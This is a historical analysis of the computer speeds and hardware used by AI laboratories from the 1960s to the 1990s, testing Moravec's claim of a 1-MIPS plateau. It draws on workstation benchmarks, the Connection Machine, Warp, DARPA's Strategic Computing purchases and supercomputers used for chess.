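Moravec took the Sun-3, a Sun Microsystems workstation, as typical of the mid-1980s, with a price of about $10,000 and a speed of "about 1 MIPS". Its predecessor, the Sun-2, used a close relative of the Motorola chip in the first Macintosh. McCallum puts the Macintosh at 0.5 MIPS with a 7.7 MHz clock, so the Sun-2, at 10 MHz, probably ran at about two-thirds of a MIPS. The Sun-3 had a newer chip, the 68020, and was considerably faster than the Sun-2.

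*MIPS Performance Brief 3.5, October 1988* (Mashey, 1988) compares Suns with the VAX-11/780 on a range of programs. John Mashey worked for MIPS Computer Systems, a maker of processors and workstations that shares its name with the unit. The integer tests include standard Unix tools for searching, comparing and formatting text, and the floating-point tests are mostly scientific and engineering calculations. The table gives every speed as a multiple of the VAX's.

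| Computer | Integer programs | Floating-point programs | Maker's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-3/160 | 1.9–3.0 | 1.3–2.9 | 2 |
| Sun-3/260 | 4.0–4.4 | 1.7–3.4 | 4 |
| VAX 8700 | 5.9–6.2 | 5.2–7.1 | 6 |
| Sun-4/200 | 9.9–10.8 | 3.5–7.9 | 10 |
| MIPS M/120-5 | 13.3–15.6 | 9.7–16.0 | 12 |
| MIPS M/2000-8 | 21.3–24.1 | 16.0–25.7 | 20 |

The slower Sun-3 ran at about two MIPS, twice the speed in Moravec's account, and the faster one ran at about four. People used the unit loosely enough that two MIPS can still count as part of the plateau, but four is too far above one.

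Mashey sold competing machines and had no reason to flatter Sun. Some of his Sun results are estimates because he lacked access to the machines for two of the longer Unix tests, and for the Sun-3/260 and the VAX 8700 he used the maker's rating instead of a result on the Unix tools. In a test he did run, a parser generator took 101 seconds on the VAX, 48 on the Sun-3/160 and 12 on the Sun-4. He cautioned that a 20-MIPS rating meant anything from 15 to 25 times the speed of a VAX. His company rated the M/120-5 at 12 MIPS, but the rating would have been 19 MIPS if the VAX used for comparison had run slower software.

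The Sun-4, introduced in 1987, was Sun's first workstation to score far outside the 1-MIPS range on any of these tests. It used a reduced instruction set (RISC) processor, which executes simple instructions very quickly. None of the tests was in Lisp, though, and a typical AI program gained less. In KSL's trials with SOAR, the Sun-4/260 ran at roughly three times the speed of a KL10, only slightly faster than the Explorer II Plus. That is equivalent to 3 to 5 MIPS, about half the Sun-4's rating or less.

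### Old and new machines in one laboratory

Equipment lists help show when a laboratory left the plateau, since sales dates show only when it could have. Stanford University (1988) listed SUMEX-AIM's equipment that June in a report to the National Institutes of Health. The facility had a Sun-4/280 with 32 megabytes of memory and a Sun-3/180 with 8. It also had two VAX-11/750s with 2 megabytes each, which by then only stored files, and the DEC 2060, which was still running while the staff phased it out. Researchers also had their Lisp machines and Macintoshes.

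The Sun-4 was about fifteen times as fast as one of the VAXes and had sixteen times as much memory. This laboratory had machines running at 0.65 MIPS and at 10 MIPS in 1988, so a historian could accurately cite either figure.

The Sun-4 had two large disks and a tape drive, so it was probably a shared server rather than one person's workstation. With five programs running at once, each would have had about 2 MIPS, no more than the sole user of a Sun-3 had.

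Stanford University also reported that computers with the 68020 or a RISC processor now rivalled Lisp machines on Lisp benchmarks. Its staff were in no hurry to switch, because ordinary workstations had much less developed software for writing Lisp programs. Lisp machines, however, were worse at mail and word processing. No single workstation did everything the staff wanted, so they expected to keep using several kinds. They were most enthusiastic about the Macintosh II with a Lisp processor on an added board, which combined an ordinary workstation with a Lisp machine.

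KSL bought a lot of Macintoshes. About a year later, Macintosh IIs made up 80 of its 116 machines. The Macintosh II used the same 68020 as the Sun-3, so it probably ran at about 2 MIPS. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 116 did. Adding one 10-MIPS Sun-4 would then have raised the average to

(116 × 2 + 10) ÷ 117 = 2.07 MIPS

The laboratory would have had to replace 29 machines, a quarter of the total, with Sun-4s to raise the average to 4 MIPS. A laboratory's fastest computer can easily arrive several years before its average computer gets any faster.

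### Moravec's dates side by side

Moravec gave several dates for the recovery. His *Power and Presence* gives those for personal computers from 1993 on, and his 1998 paper gives the others.

| Date | Speed (MIPS) | What ran at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Close of the 1980s | 10 | Widely available computers |
| 1990 | 1 | A low-end personal computer costing $1,000 |
| 1992 | 15 | The workstation for Sphinx II, a speech recogniser |
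| 1993 | 10 | Personal computers |
| 1994 | 30 | Individual AI and robotics programs |
| 1995 | 30 | Personal computers |
| 1996 | 50 | The computer for EQP, a theorem prover |
| 1997 | Over 100 | Personal computers |
| 1998 | 500 | Individual AI and robotics programs |

The figures of ten MIPS around 1989 and one MIPS in 1990 are compatible only because they refer to computers at different prices. In McCallum's list, Sun's SPARCstation 1, a desktop successor to the Sun-4, cost $8,995 in 1989 and ran at 10 MIPS, and DEC's competing DECstation 3100 ran at 10.1. The list also includes a 1990 Dell with Intel's 486 chip, which cost $7,899 and ran at 8.7 MIPS. The Sun and the Dell both provided 1.1 MIPS per $1,000, almost exactly the price Moravec gave for 1990.

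He was therefore right about the cost of a MIPS, but the figure doesn't show which computers AI researchers used. The SPARCstation cost slightly less than his price for a Sun-3 and ran about five times as fast as the slower Sun-3. A group that kept spending $10,000 per computer had 10-MIPS machines by 1989 or 1990. His line, which stays at 1 MIPS until 1990, fits only researchers who had by then moved from $10,000 workstations to $1,000 personal computers.

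Bell and Dave Nelson, the founder of the workstation company Apollo, sorted computers into classes by price. A supercomputer cost $10 million, a mainframe $1 million, a department's minicomputer $100,000, an office workstation $10,000 and a small personal computer $1,000. *Power and Presence* describes AI researchers moving down this list one class at a time, from supercomputers in the mid-1960s to workstations in the late 1980s. Bell estimated that semiconductor memory became ten times cheaper every five years from 1972, which is roughly the pace of the researchers' later moves.

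Computers within each class kept improving. Bell described the buyers of large machines as having a constant budget and knowing what they would pay before they knew what the computer did. AI researchers, by contrast, had good reason to keep moving to a cheaper class, because more people could then have a computer. There is less evidence that they had made the final move, to the $1,000 machine, by 1990. KSL's most common computer was the Macintosh II, which was faster than that machine. Moravec's *Power and Presence* put the price of personal computers in the 1990s at "a few thousand dollars", which already bought more than one MIPS at his own price per MIPS.

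Moravec's later dates for personal computers are about two or three years behind the market. In McCallum's list, a $2,999 Dell reached 11 MIPS in 1991, another at the same price reached 62 in 1993, and a $2,699 model reached 140 in 1995. Moravec put personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. The gap would make sense if he meant the computers people had on their desks rather than the newest ones in the shops, since most offices keep a computer for several years.

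The best general-purpose workstation in a well-equipped laboratory therefore left the 1-MIPS range in 1987 or 1988, with the Sun-4. If 4 MIPS counts as leaving that range, a group with a Sun-3/260 did so a year or so earlier. The average researcher's computer probably followed between 1989 and 1991, as SPARCstations and 486 machines replaced Sun-3s and Macintosh IIs. Moravec's date of 1990 is reasonable for the average computer but two or three years late for the newest. SAIL ran its KL10 until 1991, which fits his date even better, but the KL10 was unusually old by then.

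### From 1990 to 1998

After the freeze, Moravec wrote, the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year. Starting from 1 MIPS in 1990, that gives

power in year *t* = 2^(*t* − 1990) MIPS

or 16 MIPS in 1994 and 256 in 1998. His own figures for those years are 30 and 500, about twice as high. They fit yearly doubling very well if AI programs already had 2 MIPS in 1990, the speed of a Sun-3/160 or a Macintosh II. If they already had the 10 MIPS of a SPARCstation, the rise to 30 MIPS by 1994 was only threefold, and much slower than he described.

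Computing power also grew more slowly in his two examples. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation, and EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a sixty-year-old problem in algebra, in 1996 on a 50-MIPS computer at Argonne National Laboratory. Speed rose a little over threefold in those four years, whereas yearly doubling would have raised it sixteenfold. Two programs from different laboratories are a poor basis for a growth rate, and Sphinx II also had special signal-processing circuits that Moravec rated at another 100 MIPS. But the two programs show that well-known AI results of the mid-1990s did not need the fastest computer on sale.

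Personal computers did improve at about the rate he gave. From the 1991 Dell to the 1995 Dell, speed rose nearly thirteenfold for about the same price, doubling every 13 months. Sun's desktop machines improved more slowly. Their speed doubled about every 20 months from the Sun-3/160 of 1985 to the SPARCstation 1 of 1989, and at about the same rate from there to the 78-MIPS SPARCstation 20 in McCallum's list for 1994, so 1990 was not a turning point for them.

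## The Connection Machine and other parallel computers in AI labs

In 1986, a new company called Thinking Machines began selling the Connection Machine, a computer rated at 2,000 MIPS, when a fast Sun-3 workstation ran at about 4. MIT received one of the first. Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the company, had conceived the machine at MIT's AI laboratory and meant it for AI programs. In 1998, Hanson brought it up as a possible exception to Moravec's plateau. Moravec replied that he had tried one and had never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it.

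### One processor for every piece of data

In an ordinary computer, a single processor fetches data from a large memory one piece at a time, so nearly all of the memory is idle at any moment. Hillis wanted to search semantic networks, which are large collections of linked facts. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of US military funding for intelligent machines, his solution was to divide the memory into tens of thousands of small parts, each with its own very simple processor.

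A full-sized machine had 65,536 of these processors, sixteen to a chip. Each one handled a single bit at a time. Tucker and Robertson, in *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, explain that to add two numbers, a processor read one bit of each from its memory, added them together with the carry from the previous step, stored the result and kept the new carry. This took 0.75 microseconds per bit, or 24 microseconds for a 32-bit number. A KA10 had needed only 2.6 microseconds for an addition in 1967. But all 65,536 processors added at the same time, which gives

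65,536 ÷ 24 microseconds = 2,700 million additions a second

Tucker and Robertson quote 2,000 million, after allowing for the time to decode instructions.

The front end was an ordinary computer, either a VAX or a Symbolics 3600. It ran the program and sent each instruction to all the processors, which executed it at the same time, each on its own data. A processor could skip an instruction but could not run a different one instead. If a program had to treat half its data one way and half another, it processed the halves one after the other, with half the processors idle each time.

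Processors could exchange data through a grid or a router. On the grid, every processor passed a number to its neighbour in the same direction. The router could carry a message from any processor to any other, but messages slowed each other down. On the second model, the CM-2, a 32-bit addition took about 26 microseconds. Moving a number to a neighbouring processor took 96 microseconds, nearly four times as long, and a typical message through the router took about 600, or about 23 times as long.

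### Prices, peak speeds and owners

The third model, the CM-5, used SPARC chips, the kind in Sun's workstations, instead of one-bit processors. The table gives peak speeds, in MIPS for whole-number arithmetic and in billions of floating-point operations per second (GFLOPS) for scientific arithmetic.

| | CM-1 | CM-2 | CM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced or first delivered | 1986 | 1987 | 1992 |
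| Processors | Up to 65,536, one-bit | Up to 65,536, one-bit | SPARC chips, 256 in one 1993 machine |
| Largest memory | 32 MB | 512 MB | – |
| Peak MIPS | 2,000 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Peak GFLOPS | – | 32 | Over 80 |

The CM-2 reached 32 GFLOPS only with 2,048 optional floating-point chips, according to *The Connection Machine CM-2*, a University at Buffalo lecture slide. The CM-5 speeds come from the company's brochure *CM-5 Scale 5* and are for two differently equipped versions of one large system. Sources also disagree about the CM-1's speed. *Final Report*, a history of the company on an MIT course site, puts it at only 1,000 MIPS.

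A full CM-2 probably cost no more than about $15 million. In 1989 two programs running on CM-2s won Gordon Bell Prizes, which reward fast scientific computing. According to the timeline in *connection machine*, one won for absolute speed, at 6 GFLOPS, and the other for value, at 0.4 GFLOPS per million dollars. If the second program ran no faster than the first, its machine cost at most 6 ÷ 0.4 = $15 million. Moravec put the smallest CM-5 at a few million dollars, too expensive for any AI project he knew of.

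Few AI groups had a full-sized machine. Moravec recalled that a handful of AI centres, including the research institute SRI, were given CM-2s with 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of the maximum. A machine of that size had a peak speed of about 156 MIPS.

Thinking Machines also sold few Connection Machines. It had sold about a dozen CM-1s by the summer of 1987. About half went to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA), which bought them for researchers it funded. Roland and Shiman give two totals for all three models, 125 and 150, and count at least 24 purchases by DARPA. Many of the other buyers were outside AI.

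### Moravec's trial in 1992

Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 and tried to move one of his robot programs to a 4,096-processor CM-2. The program mapped the robot's surroundings as a grid of cells and used thousands of sensor readings to update its estimate of whether each cell was occupied. A sonar echo from two metres away, for example, is evidence that the space in front of the robot is empty for two metres and that there is an object beyond it.

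Moravec told Hanson that the program used two separate grids and had to realign them repeatedly. Presumably one held the map and the other held the evidence from the latest reading, which the robot had taken from a new position and facing a new direction. Although the task seems well suited to a grid of processors with one map cell in each, every realignment meant moving numbers between processors. Moravec wrote the program in about half a dozen ways, and communication delays kept every version to 40 effective MIPS or less.

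Tucker and Robertson's timings make this result easy to believe. Suppose a program moves a number one step across the grid before every addition. It then spends 26 microseconds on arithmetic out of every 122, so a 4,096-processor machine delivers

156 × 26 ÷ 122 = 33 MIPS

If every addition needed a message through the router instead, the speed would fall to about 6 MIPS. To reach 40 MIPS, the program could send at most about one router message for every eight additions. These timings are for a full-sized machine, and a small one may have handled messages somewhat faster.

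The workstation on Moravec's desk, a Sparc-2, ran at 20 MIPS. He concluded that two of them would be better, cheaper and more convenient than a scarce computer that needed its own style of programming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*, a slide from his robotics work, describes the same kind of mapping running in real time on workstations, with a navigation failure about every 1,000 metres. Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, also recommended linking workstations with fast switches instead of using special-purpose parallel machines.

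The CM-2 would have compared better when it went on sale in 1987. A Sun-3 then ran at two to four MIPS, so 40 MIPS would have been ten to twenty times as fast as the computer on a researcher's desk. By 1992 most of that advantage had gone. Moravec's disappointing result explains why AI researchers might have ignored a machine they were given, but it was still far above 1 MIPS, so it doesn't justify leaving the machine out of a record of the computing power available to them.

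He said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. Roland and Shiman agree that many Connection Machines seem to have sat idle, and blame the difficulty of programming them. Tucker and Robertson gave a much more favorable account in 1988, reporting that programmers adapted quickly and that most applications took less than a person-year. Both men had worked at Thinking Machines, and their examples were applications that had succeeded.

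### Vision

Pictures suit this kind of computer because a program can give each point its own processor and apply the same operation to every point. One early success was a program by Michael Drumheller and Tomaso Poggio of MIT that worked out distances from a pair of pictures, as people do with two eyes. It marked the edges in both pictures, then slid one picture over the other a step at a time. At each step, every processor counted the matching edges in the small area around its point. The shift with the most matches gave the distance at that point. Finally, the program filled in the areas between edges.

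Sliding one picture over the other requires communication only between neighbouring processors, which is fast. On a 65,536-processor machine, the whole process, from loading two pictures of 256 by 256 points to producing a contour map, took less than two seconds. In 1976, a single simple operation on one picture of that size had taken Moravec at least ten seconds on a KA10.

A program for recognising flat objects needed more irregular communication and took about six seconds. It compared corners in the picture with corners in a stored collection of objects. Every stored feature had its own processor, so the program took the same time whether the collection contained 10 objects or 100. Little, Blelloch and Cass, working at MIT's AI laboratory, developed a set of basic operations that programmers could reuse for many vision tasks (*Algorithmic techniques for computer vision on a fine-grained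 parallel machine*, 1989).

Searching a large collection of examples is also easy to divide among processors. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz of Thinking Machines used the Connection Machine for memory-based reasoning, in which a program decides what to do with a new case by comparing it with every stored case. With one stored case per processor, the machine can make all the comparisons at once. Tucker and Robertson list memory-based reasoning among the machine's applications, along with document retrieval and machine learning, but they do not list semantic networks, the purpose Hillis had designed the machine for.

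### Training neural networks

The clearest comparison between parallel computers comes from NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce written English. It had 13,826 connections, each with an adjustable weight. To train it, a program ran an example forward through the network, compared the output with the correct pronunciation, and worked backward to calculate how to change each weight. People measured training speed in connections per second, counting the forward and backward passes together as one.

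Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg programmed NETtalk on a CM-1 with one weight in each processor. More than 16,384 processors would have been useless because the network did not have enough weights to fill them. *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987) reports that the machine was nearly twice as fast as a Cray-2 supercomputer and could handle networks of up to 16 million connections. Blelloch and Rosenberg found that communication between processors was the main obstacle to greater speed, and Moravec found the same five years later.

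The table combines their result with later ones. The Ridge 32, which ran the original NETtalk program, was about as fast as a VAX-11/780, so the last column gives approximate VAX MIPS for this one kind of program.

| Computer | Million connections per second | Multiple of the Ridge 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge 32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 36 |
| CM-1, 16,384 processors | 2.6 | 52 |
| Warp, 10 processors | 17 | 340 |
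| CM-2, 65,536 processors | 40 | 800 |
| IBM GF11, 356 processors | 900 | 18,000 |

The first four rows come from *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988). The CM-2 figure is from Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, who counted weight updates and may not have used the NETtalk network. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), of Carnegie Mellon, measured the last figure on an experimental IBM computer with 356 of its 566 processors working. The multiples may be somewhat too high, because nobody had reason to tune the original program as carefully as the later ones. But tuning would have to account for a factor of 50 to bring even the CM-1 down to 1 MIPS.

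### Warp and the Navlab

Warp, the computer in the fourth row, had only ten processors, but each was powerful, with its own fast arithmetic chips and its own program. Carnegie Mellon developed it with DARPA funding, and General Electric manufactured it. The processors were connected in a line and passed data to their neighbours very quickly. A complete system cost about $350,000 and had a peak speed of 0.1 GFLOPS. A VAX 8650, which ran at 7 MIPS, cost $400,000 in 1985.

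Pomerleau and colleagues wrote two training programs for it. In the first, each processor simulated a tenth of the network, and the weights had to fit in the processors' own memories. In the second, each of the first nine processors simulated the whole network on ten different examples. The weights passed from one processor to the next, and each processor used a weight ten times before it needed another. The last processor collected the changes and updated the weights. Each pass of the weights covered ninety examples, so communication took little of the time.

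Carnegie Mellon also installed a Warp in the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van that researchers used to test self-driving. By March 1988 they were training a network to find the road from camera and laser images. This work led to ALVINN, a neural network that steered the van. The network had 105,084 connections, and a training run went through about 50,000 simulated road images 40 times:

105,084 × 50,000 × 40 = 210 billion connections

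At 17 million connections a second, Warp finished in about three and a half hours. Making and loading the artificial road images brought the total to five hours, so the group could start a run in the evening and have the result the next morning. The Ridge, at 0.05 million connections a second, would have taken seven weeks for the same run.

Moravec argued against building special computers for vision and robotics, saying that they always took about five years to become usable and that by then the same power was cheaper in ordinary machines. His estimate of the delay fits Warp fairly well. Work began in October 1983, General Electric delivered the first production model in April 1987, and the neural-network programming started that September. But his claim about ordinary machines does not fit. A Sun-4, the fastest Sun of 1987, ran floating-point programs at roughly four to eight times the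 speed of a VAX, so matching one Warp on NETtalk would have taken more than forty Sun-4s.

Few laboratories had a Warp. DARPA's applications office asked for seven in 1985, and Carnegie Mellon later gave General Electric a $2.6 million contract for the production version. If the contract covered those seven machines, each cost about $370,000, close to the later price.

### The Butterfly and the Fifth Generation

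BBN's Butterfly joined up to 128 ordinary microprocessors to a common memory through a fast switch, and each processor could run a different program. Each was a Motorola 68000, the chip in the first Macintosh, and ran at about 0.5 MIPS. A Butterfly with 128 processors had a peak of about 64 MIPS, and one with 16 had a peak of about 8. A program that wasn't divided among processors used only one, so it ran at about half the supposed plateau of one MIPS.

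DARPA wanted Butterflies for expert systems, which solve problems by applying large numbers of rules. According to Roland and Shiman, Berkeley and the University of Rochester received the first ones in the summer of 1984. Research sites had nineteen by March 1986, though only two had the full 128 processors. Butterflies reached AI laboratories two years before the Connection Machine, and even the small ones were nominally several times as powerful as a VAX.

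Other parallel computers for AI never became products. Columbia University built DADO to run rule-based programs and designed Non-Von to search databases, but DARPA stopped funding both. BBN planned a much larger successor to the Butterfly, called the Monarch, but the project ran over budget and ended in 1989.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build parallel computers for programs written as logical statements. Its engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, and one inference takes many ordinary instructions, so the ratings do not convert exactly to MIPS. The project affected American laboratories mainly through their budgets, because fear of Japanese competition helped DARPA get money from Congress.

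### What Strategic Computing bought

DARPA called its response Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman estimate that between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in pursuit of machine intelligence. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Moravec's statements that AI funding fell during the freeze and that the field had received only "the few millions spent on it over decades", too little for a supercomputer even if everyone had pooled it.

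Most of the billion went to things other than computers for AI researchers, including chip manufacturing, software and military demonstrations. The programme's aim also changed. As early as 1987 Stephen Squires, who ran its computer-design part, drafted a plan to concentrate on fast machines for scientific calculation instead of AI. His part had received about $85 million for the fiscal years 1985 to 1987, much of it to develop prototypes.

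A separate fund spent more than $15 million on finished machines for researchers from 1984 to 1992. That is several times Moravec's "few millions", from just one fund at one agency. It would have covered the purchase of a full-sized CM-2, but not the staff and upkeep. Spread over those years, it would have bought at most about two KL10 systems a year.

DARPA's purchases fit the other half of Moravec's explanation, that laboratories spent their money on more and cheaper machines. In March 1984 DARPA approved thirty Symbolics 3600s for $2,759,325, or $92,000 each. A later order for twenty of a smaller Symbolics model cost $54,600 per machine. By early 1986 researchers had almost stopped asking for Lisp machines and wanted Sun workstations, which cost a third or a quarter as much. DARPA had ordered 45 Suns by June. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* estimates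 that DARPA had spent more than $8 million on Lisp machines by the end of 1985, and says they were close to obsolete within a couple of years.

In the mid-1980s the price of a researcher's computer fell while the total budget rose. Budget cuts reduced purchases in 1987 and 1988, but purchases recovered in 1989, when the money went mainly to parallel computers. Funding may well have fallen in the 1970s, when ARPA cancelled SAIL's Super Foonly. But a shrinking total budget does not explain slow computers in the 1980s, at least in the laboratories DARPA supported.

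### Peak and delivered speed

Programs varied enormously in how much of a parallel computer's peak speed they achieved. The table includes some scientific programs for comparison. The three NETtalk results are based on four arithmetic operations per connection, the minimum for training, with a multiplication and an addition in each direction. The GF11's peak is its full 11 GFLOPS scaled down to the 356 working processors.

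| Computer and program | Peak | Delivered | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-1, 16,384 processors, NETtalk | 500 MIPS | 10 | 2% |
| CM-2, full size, multiplying large matrices | 32 GFLOPS | 5 | 16% |
| CM-2, 1989 prize for speed | 32 GFLOPS | 6 | 19% |
| CM-2, 4,096 processors, Moravec's mapping | 156 MIPS | 40 | 26% |
| CM-5, 256 processors, linear equations | 32.8 GFLOPS | 15.1 | 46% |
| GF11, 356 processors, NETtalk | 6.9 GFLOPS | 3.6 | 52% |
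| CM-2, full size, evaluating polynomials | 32 GFLOPS | 20 | 63% |
| Warp, NETtalk | 0.1 GFLOPS | 0.068 | 68% |

The CM-5 result is from *CM-5/256*, an entry in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. On the CM-2, evaluating polynomials did best because each processor can work on one without data from the others, while multiplying matrices requires a lot of communication. Moravec's program was not unusually inefficient by this measure, since it got a larger share of the peak than the program that won the prize for speed.

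The CM-1's 2 percent figure is partly unfair, because its peak speed is measured in additions and a processor that works one bit at a time takes far longer to multiply. DARPA had kept floating-point hardware out of its first parallel machines. It wanted to save money, thought AI programs would not need the hardware, and did not want supercomputer makers such as Cray to think it was funding their competitors. Neural networks turned out to need a lot of floating-point arithmetic.

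These programs could at least use all the processors. Many AI programs could not, and a simple formula gives the effect. If the front end has to do a share *s* of the operations by itself, at speed *F*, and the parallel processors do the rest at speed *P*, the average speed is

1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *F* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *P*)

If a 1 MIPS front end is paired with a full CM-2 running at 2,500 MIPS, a program that leaves 1 percent of its work on the front end runs at 96 MIPS. The speed falls to 10 MIPS if 10 percent stays there, and to 2 MIPS if half does. A program that reasoned one step at a time, with each step dependent on the last, therefore gained almost nothing from 65,536 processors.

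In the few laboratories that had these machines, neural-network training ran at least fifty times faster than 1 MIPS from 1987, and the early stages of vision ran many times faster than 1 MIPS from about 1986. Searching big collections of examples probably did too. For planning, expert systems and most other Lisp programs, the best evidence of higher speeds before 1990 still comes from ordinary workstations and the last Lisp machines, which ran at three to five times the speed of a VAX.

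## The faster machines most AI researchers did not have

From 1964, a buyer with several million dollars could get a conventional computer much faster than 1 MIPS. That year Control Data Corporation (CDC) released the 6600. Its designer, Seymour Cray, followed it with the 7600 and then, at his own company, the Cray-1. Unlike the Connection Machine, these computers did not require programmers to divide the work among thousands of processors.

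The table compares the fastest computers with the usual AI machine of the same year. McCallum rates most of these machines relative to the VAX-11/780. He does not list the PDP-6, so its figure is the KA10's divided by 1.5. The figures for the Cray X-MP and Cray-2 are cruder, because they are the Cray-1's rating scaled up in proportion to the floating-point speeds in *Computer History*, a page of notes on individual machines. *Computer History* gives two speeds for the Cray-1, so these figures are ranges.

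| Year | Fast computer | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Usual AI machine | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 5.4 | PDP-6 | 0.13 | 40 |
| 1969 | CDC 7600 | 14 | KA10 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 1978 | Cray-1 | 86 | KL10 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 1983 | Cray X-MP | 140–250 | VAX-11/780 | 1 | 140–250 |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | 340–1,300 | Sun-3/160 | 2 | 170–630 |

The gap grew in the 1980s as AI laboratories moved to cheaper machines. Moravec estimated that the supercomputers of 1990 performed a billion calculations per second, or 1,000 MIPS, a thousand times his figure for that year's AI computers.

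But these ratios are mostly for scientific arithmetic. McCallum's ratings for the 7600 and the Cray-1 exactly equal their speeds at solving linear equations, 2 and 12 million operations a second, divided by the VAX's 0.14 million. AI programs gained less. By the timings in *Takeuchi function of various types*, the Cray-1 was about ten times as fast as SAIL's KL10 on TAK. On Boyer's theorem prover, the newer Cray X-MP was only five times as fast as the KL10. In training the NETtalk neural network, a CM-1 was nearly twice as fast as a Cray-2 and about fifty times as fast as a VAX, so the Cray-2 was a little under thirty times as fast as a VAX. With the software of the time, these machines would probably have run AI researchers' programs 5 to 30 times faster, rather than several hundred times.

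Whether a supercomputer was good value also depended on the program. In McCallum's list, a Cray-1 cost $8 million, about nine times as much as a KL10 system at $900,000. The Cray did more than six times as much work per dollar as the KL10 when solving equations, but about the same on the Lisp benchmark TAK. A laboratory that ran mostly Lisp got fair value from a KL10, though each program ran at a tenth of the Cray's speed.

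The KL10 was not slow for a mainframe either. McCallum rates it about level with IBM's 370/168-3 of 1977, which cost $3.1 million, although another rating in his list puts the IBM machine at three times the KL10's speed.

The fastest computers on sale became about 2,000 times faster between 1961 and 1990, if the supercomputers of 1990 ran at 1,000 MIPS. IBM's Stretch, a $10.9 million computer of 1961, could do about 500,000 additions a second. Computing per dollar improved a hundred thousandfold, and the rest of that improvement came from falling prices.

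### How chess programs got their computers

Moravec allows one well-known exception to the plateau he describes, which is computer chess. Chess programs brought publicity to the companies whose computers they ran on, so the companies donated time on their best machines. He lists IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel as sponsors since 1960.

| Chess program or machine | Period | Hardware | Where it came from |
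|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.x | 1970s | CDC computers, including a Cyber 176 | Control Data |
| Belle | 1970s | Special chess circuits | Ken Thompson built it at AT&T's Bell Labs |
| Cray Blitz | 1980s | Cray supercomputers | Cray |
| Deep Thought | Late 1980s | Chess chips based on Belle | Carnegie Mellon students built it |
| Deep Blue | 1996–97 | 256 chess chips and a 32-processor computer | IBM |

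In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University's Chess 4.x series won the Minnesota Open on a Cyber 176, a computer about 20 times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used, according to the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. The Cyber 176 was a close relative of the 7600, so it probably ran at about 14 VAX MIPS. Moravec was then using SAIL's KL10, which was a tenth as fast.

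Moravec told Hanson that the CDC and Cray machines used in chess tournaments were undergoing tests before the makers shipped them to weapons laboratories. Borrowing a computer this way suits chess, because a game lasts a few hours and is scheduled in advance. It is much less useful to someone who has to change a vision program and rerun it every day.

The other exceptions he conceded are harder to check. He mentioned analyzing satellite pictures and searching for oil with seismic records, but called both closely held secrets. He also recalled that governments in the 1960s spent heavily on AI-like projects for automatic translation and managing a nuclear war.

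### Turning chess moves into MIPS

Belle, Deep Thought and Deep Blue relied on circuits built for chess, not on a fast ordinary computer. Thompson laid out Belle's circuits like a chessboard, with electronics on each square and wires running the way the pieces move, so that it could find every legal move in a position at once. Deep Thought put this design on chips, and Deep Blue used 256 such chips together.

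To put Deep Blue on his chart, Moravec asked how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to search as many positions. Chess programs on ordinary computers executed about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second:

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions a second

or about 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue never executed those instructions. Moravec put its general-purpose power at only about 1,000 MIPS, which at 16,000 instructions per position would have allowed it to examine 62,500 positions a second. Specialised circuits account for the other factor of 3,000, and they could do nothing except play chess.

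The rating also depends on other people's programming. If someone wrote an equally good chess program that needed only 8,000 instructions per position, Deep Blue's rating would fall by half with no change to the machine.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also contributed to the 1998 commentary, unintentionally showed how much this unit differs from ordinary MIPS. He guessed that a $20 programmable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips, so that less than $6,000 of extra hardware would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's ability. By Moravec's conversion, those parts would count as 3 million MIPS, as much as 6,000 of the 500-MIPS computers that AI programs used in 1998. But nobody could have run a robot or a speech recogniser on them at that speed without redesigning the circuits.

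A CDC or Cray computer running a chess program can therefore be measured on the same scale as a PDP-10, unlike Belle and its successors. Even counting only the ordinary computers, the fastest machine accessible to AI researchers had exceeded the plateau of about one MIPS by 1977 at the latest.

### The S-1 at Livermore

AI researchers also worked on a supercomputer that might have suited them better than a Cray. According to Smotherman's *S-1 Supercomputer (1975-1988)*, the S-1 began at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1975 the physicist Lowell Wood challenged two Stanford graduate students, Tom McWilliams and Curt Widdoes, to design a supercomputer from scratch. The US Navy funded the project, which planned five generations of the machine. Sixteen processors, each about as powerful as a commercial supercomputer, would share memory.

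The S-1 had close ties to SAIL. It used the PDP-10's 36-bit word, and its designers drew its circuits with a system based on SAIL's circuit-drawing program. In *An Operating System for the S-1 Computer*, McCarthy and Baskett (1978) asked Livermore for about $152,000 to continue SAIL's part in the project for eight months. SAIL had already written a simulator, an assembler and a debugger for the machine, and was helping to design the switch that connected processors to memory.

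Livermore built only one Mark I and one Mark IIA, the first two generations, according to the Computer History Wiki's *S-1 supercomputer*. Smotherman dates them to 1978 and 1982. The Mark IIA was late, so the people writing its operating system had no computer to test it on. Richard Gabriel and Rodney Brooks wrote a version of Lisp for the Mark IIA, but that Lisp was "never completely functional", according to a description Smotherman quotes.

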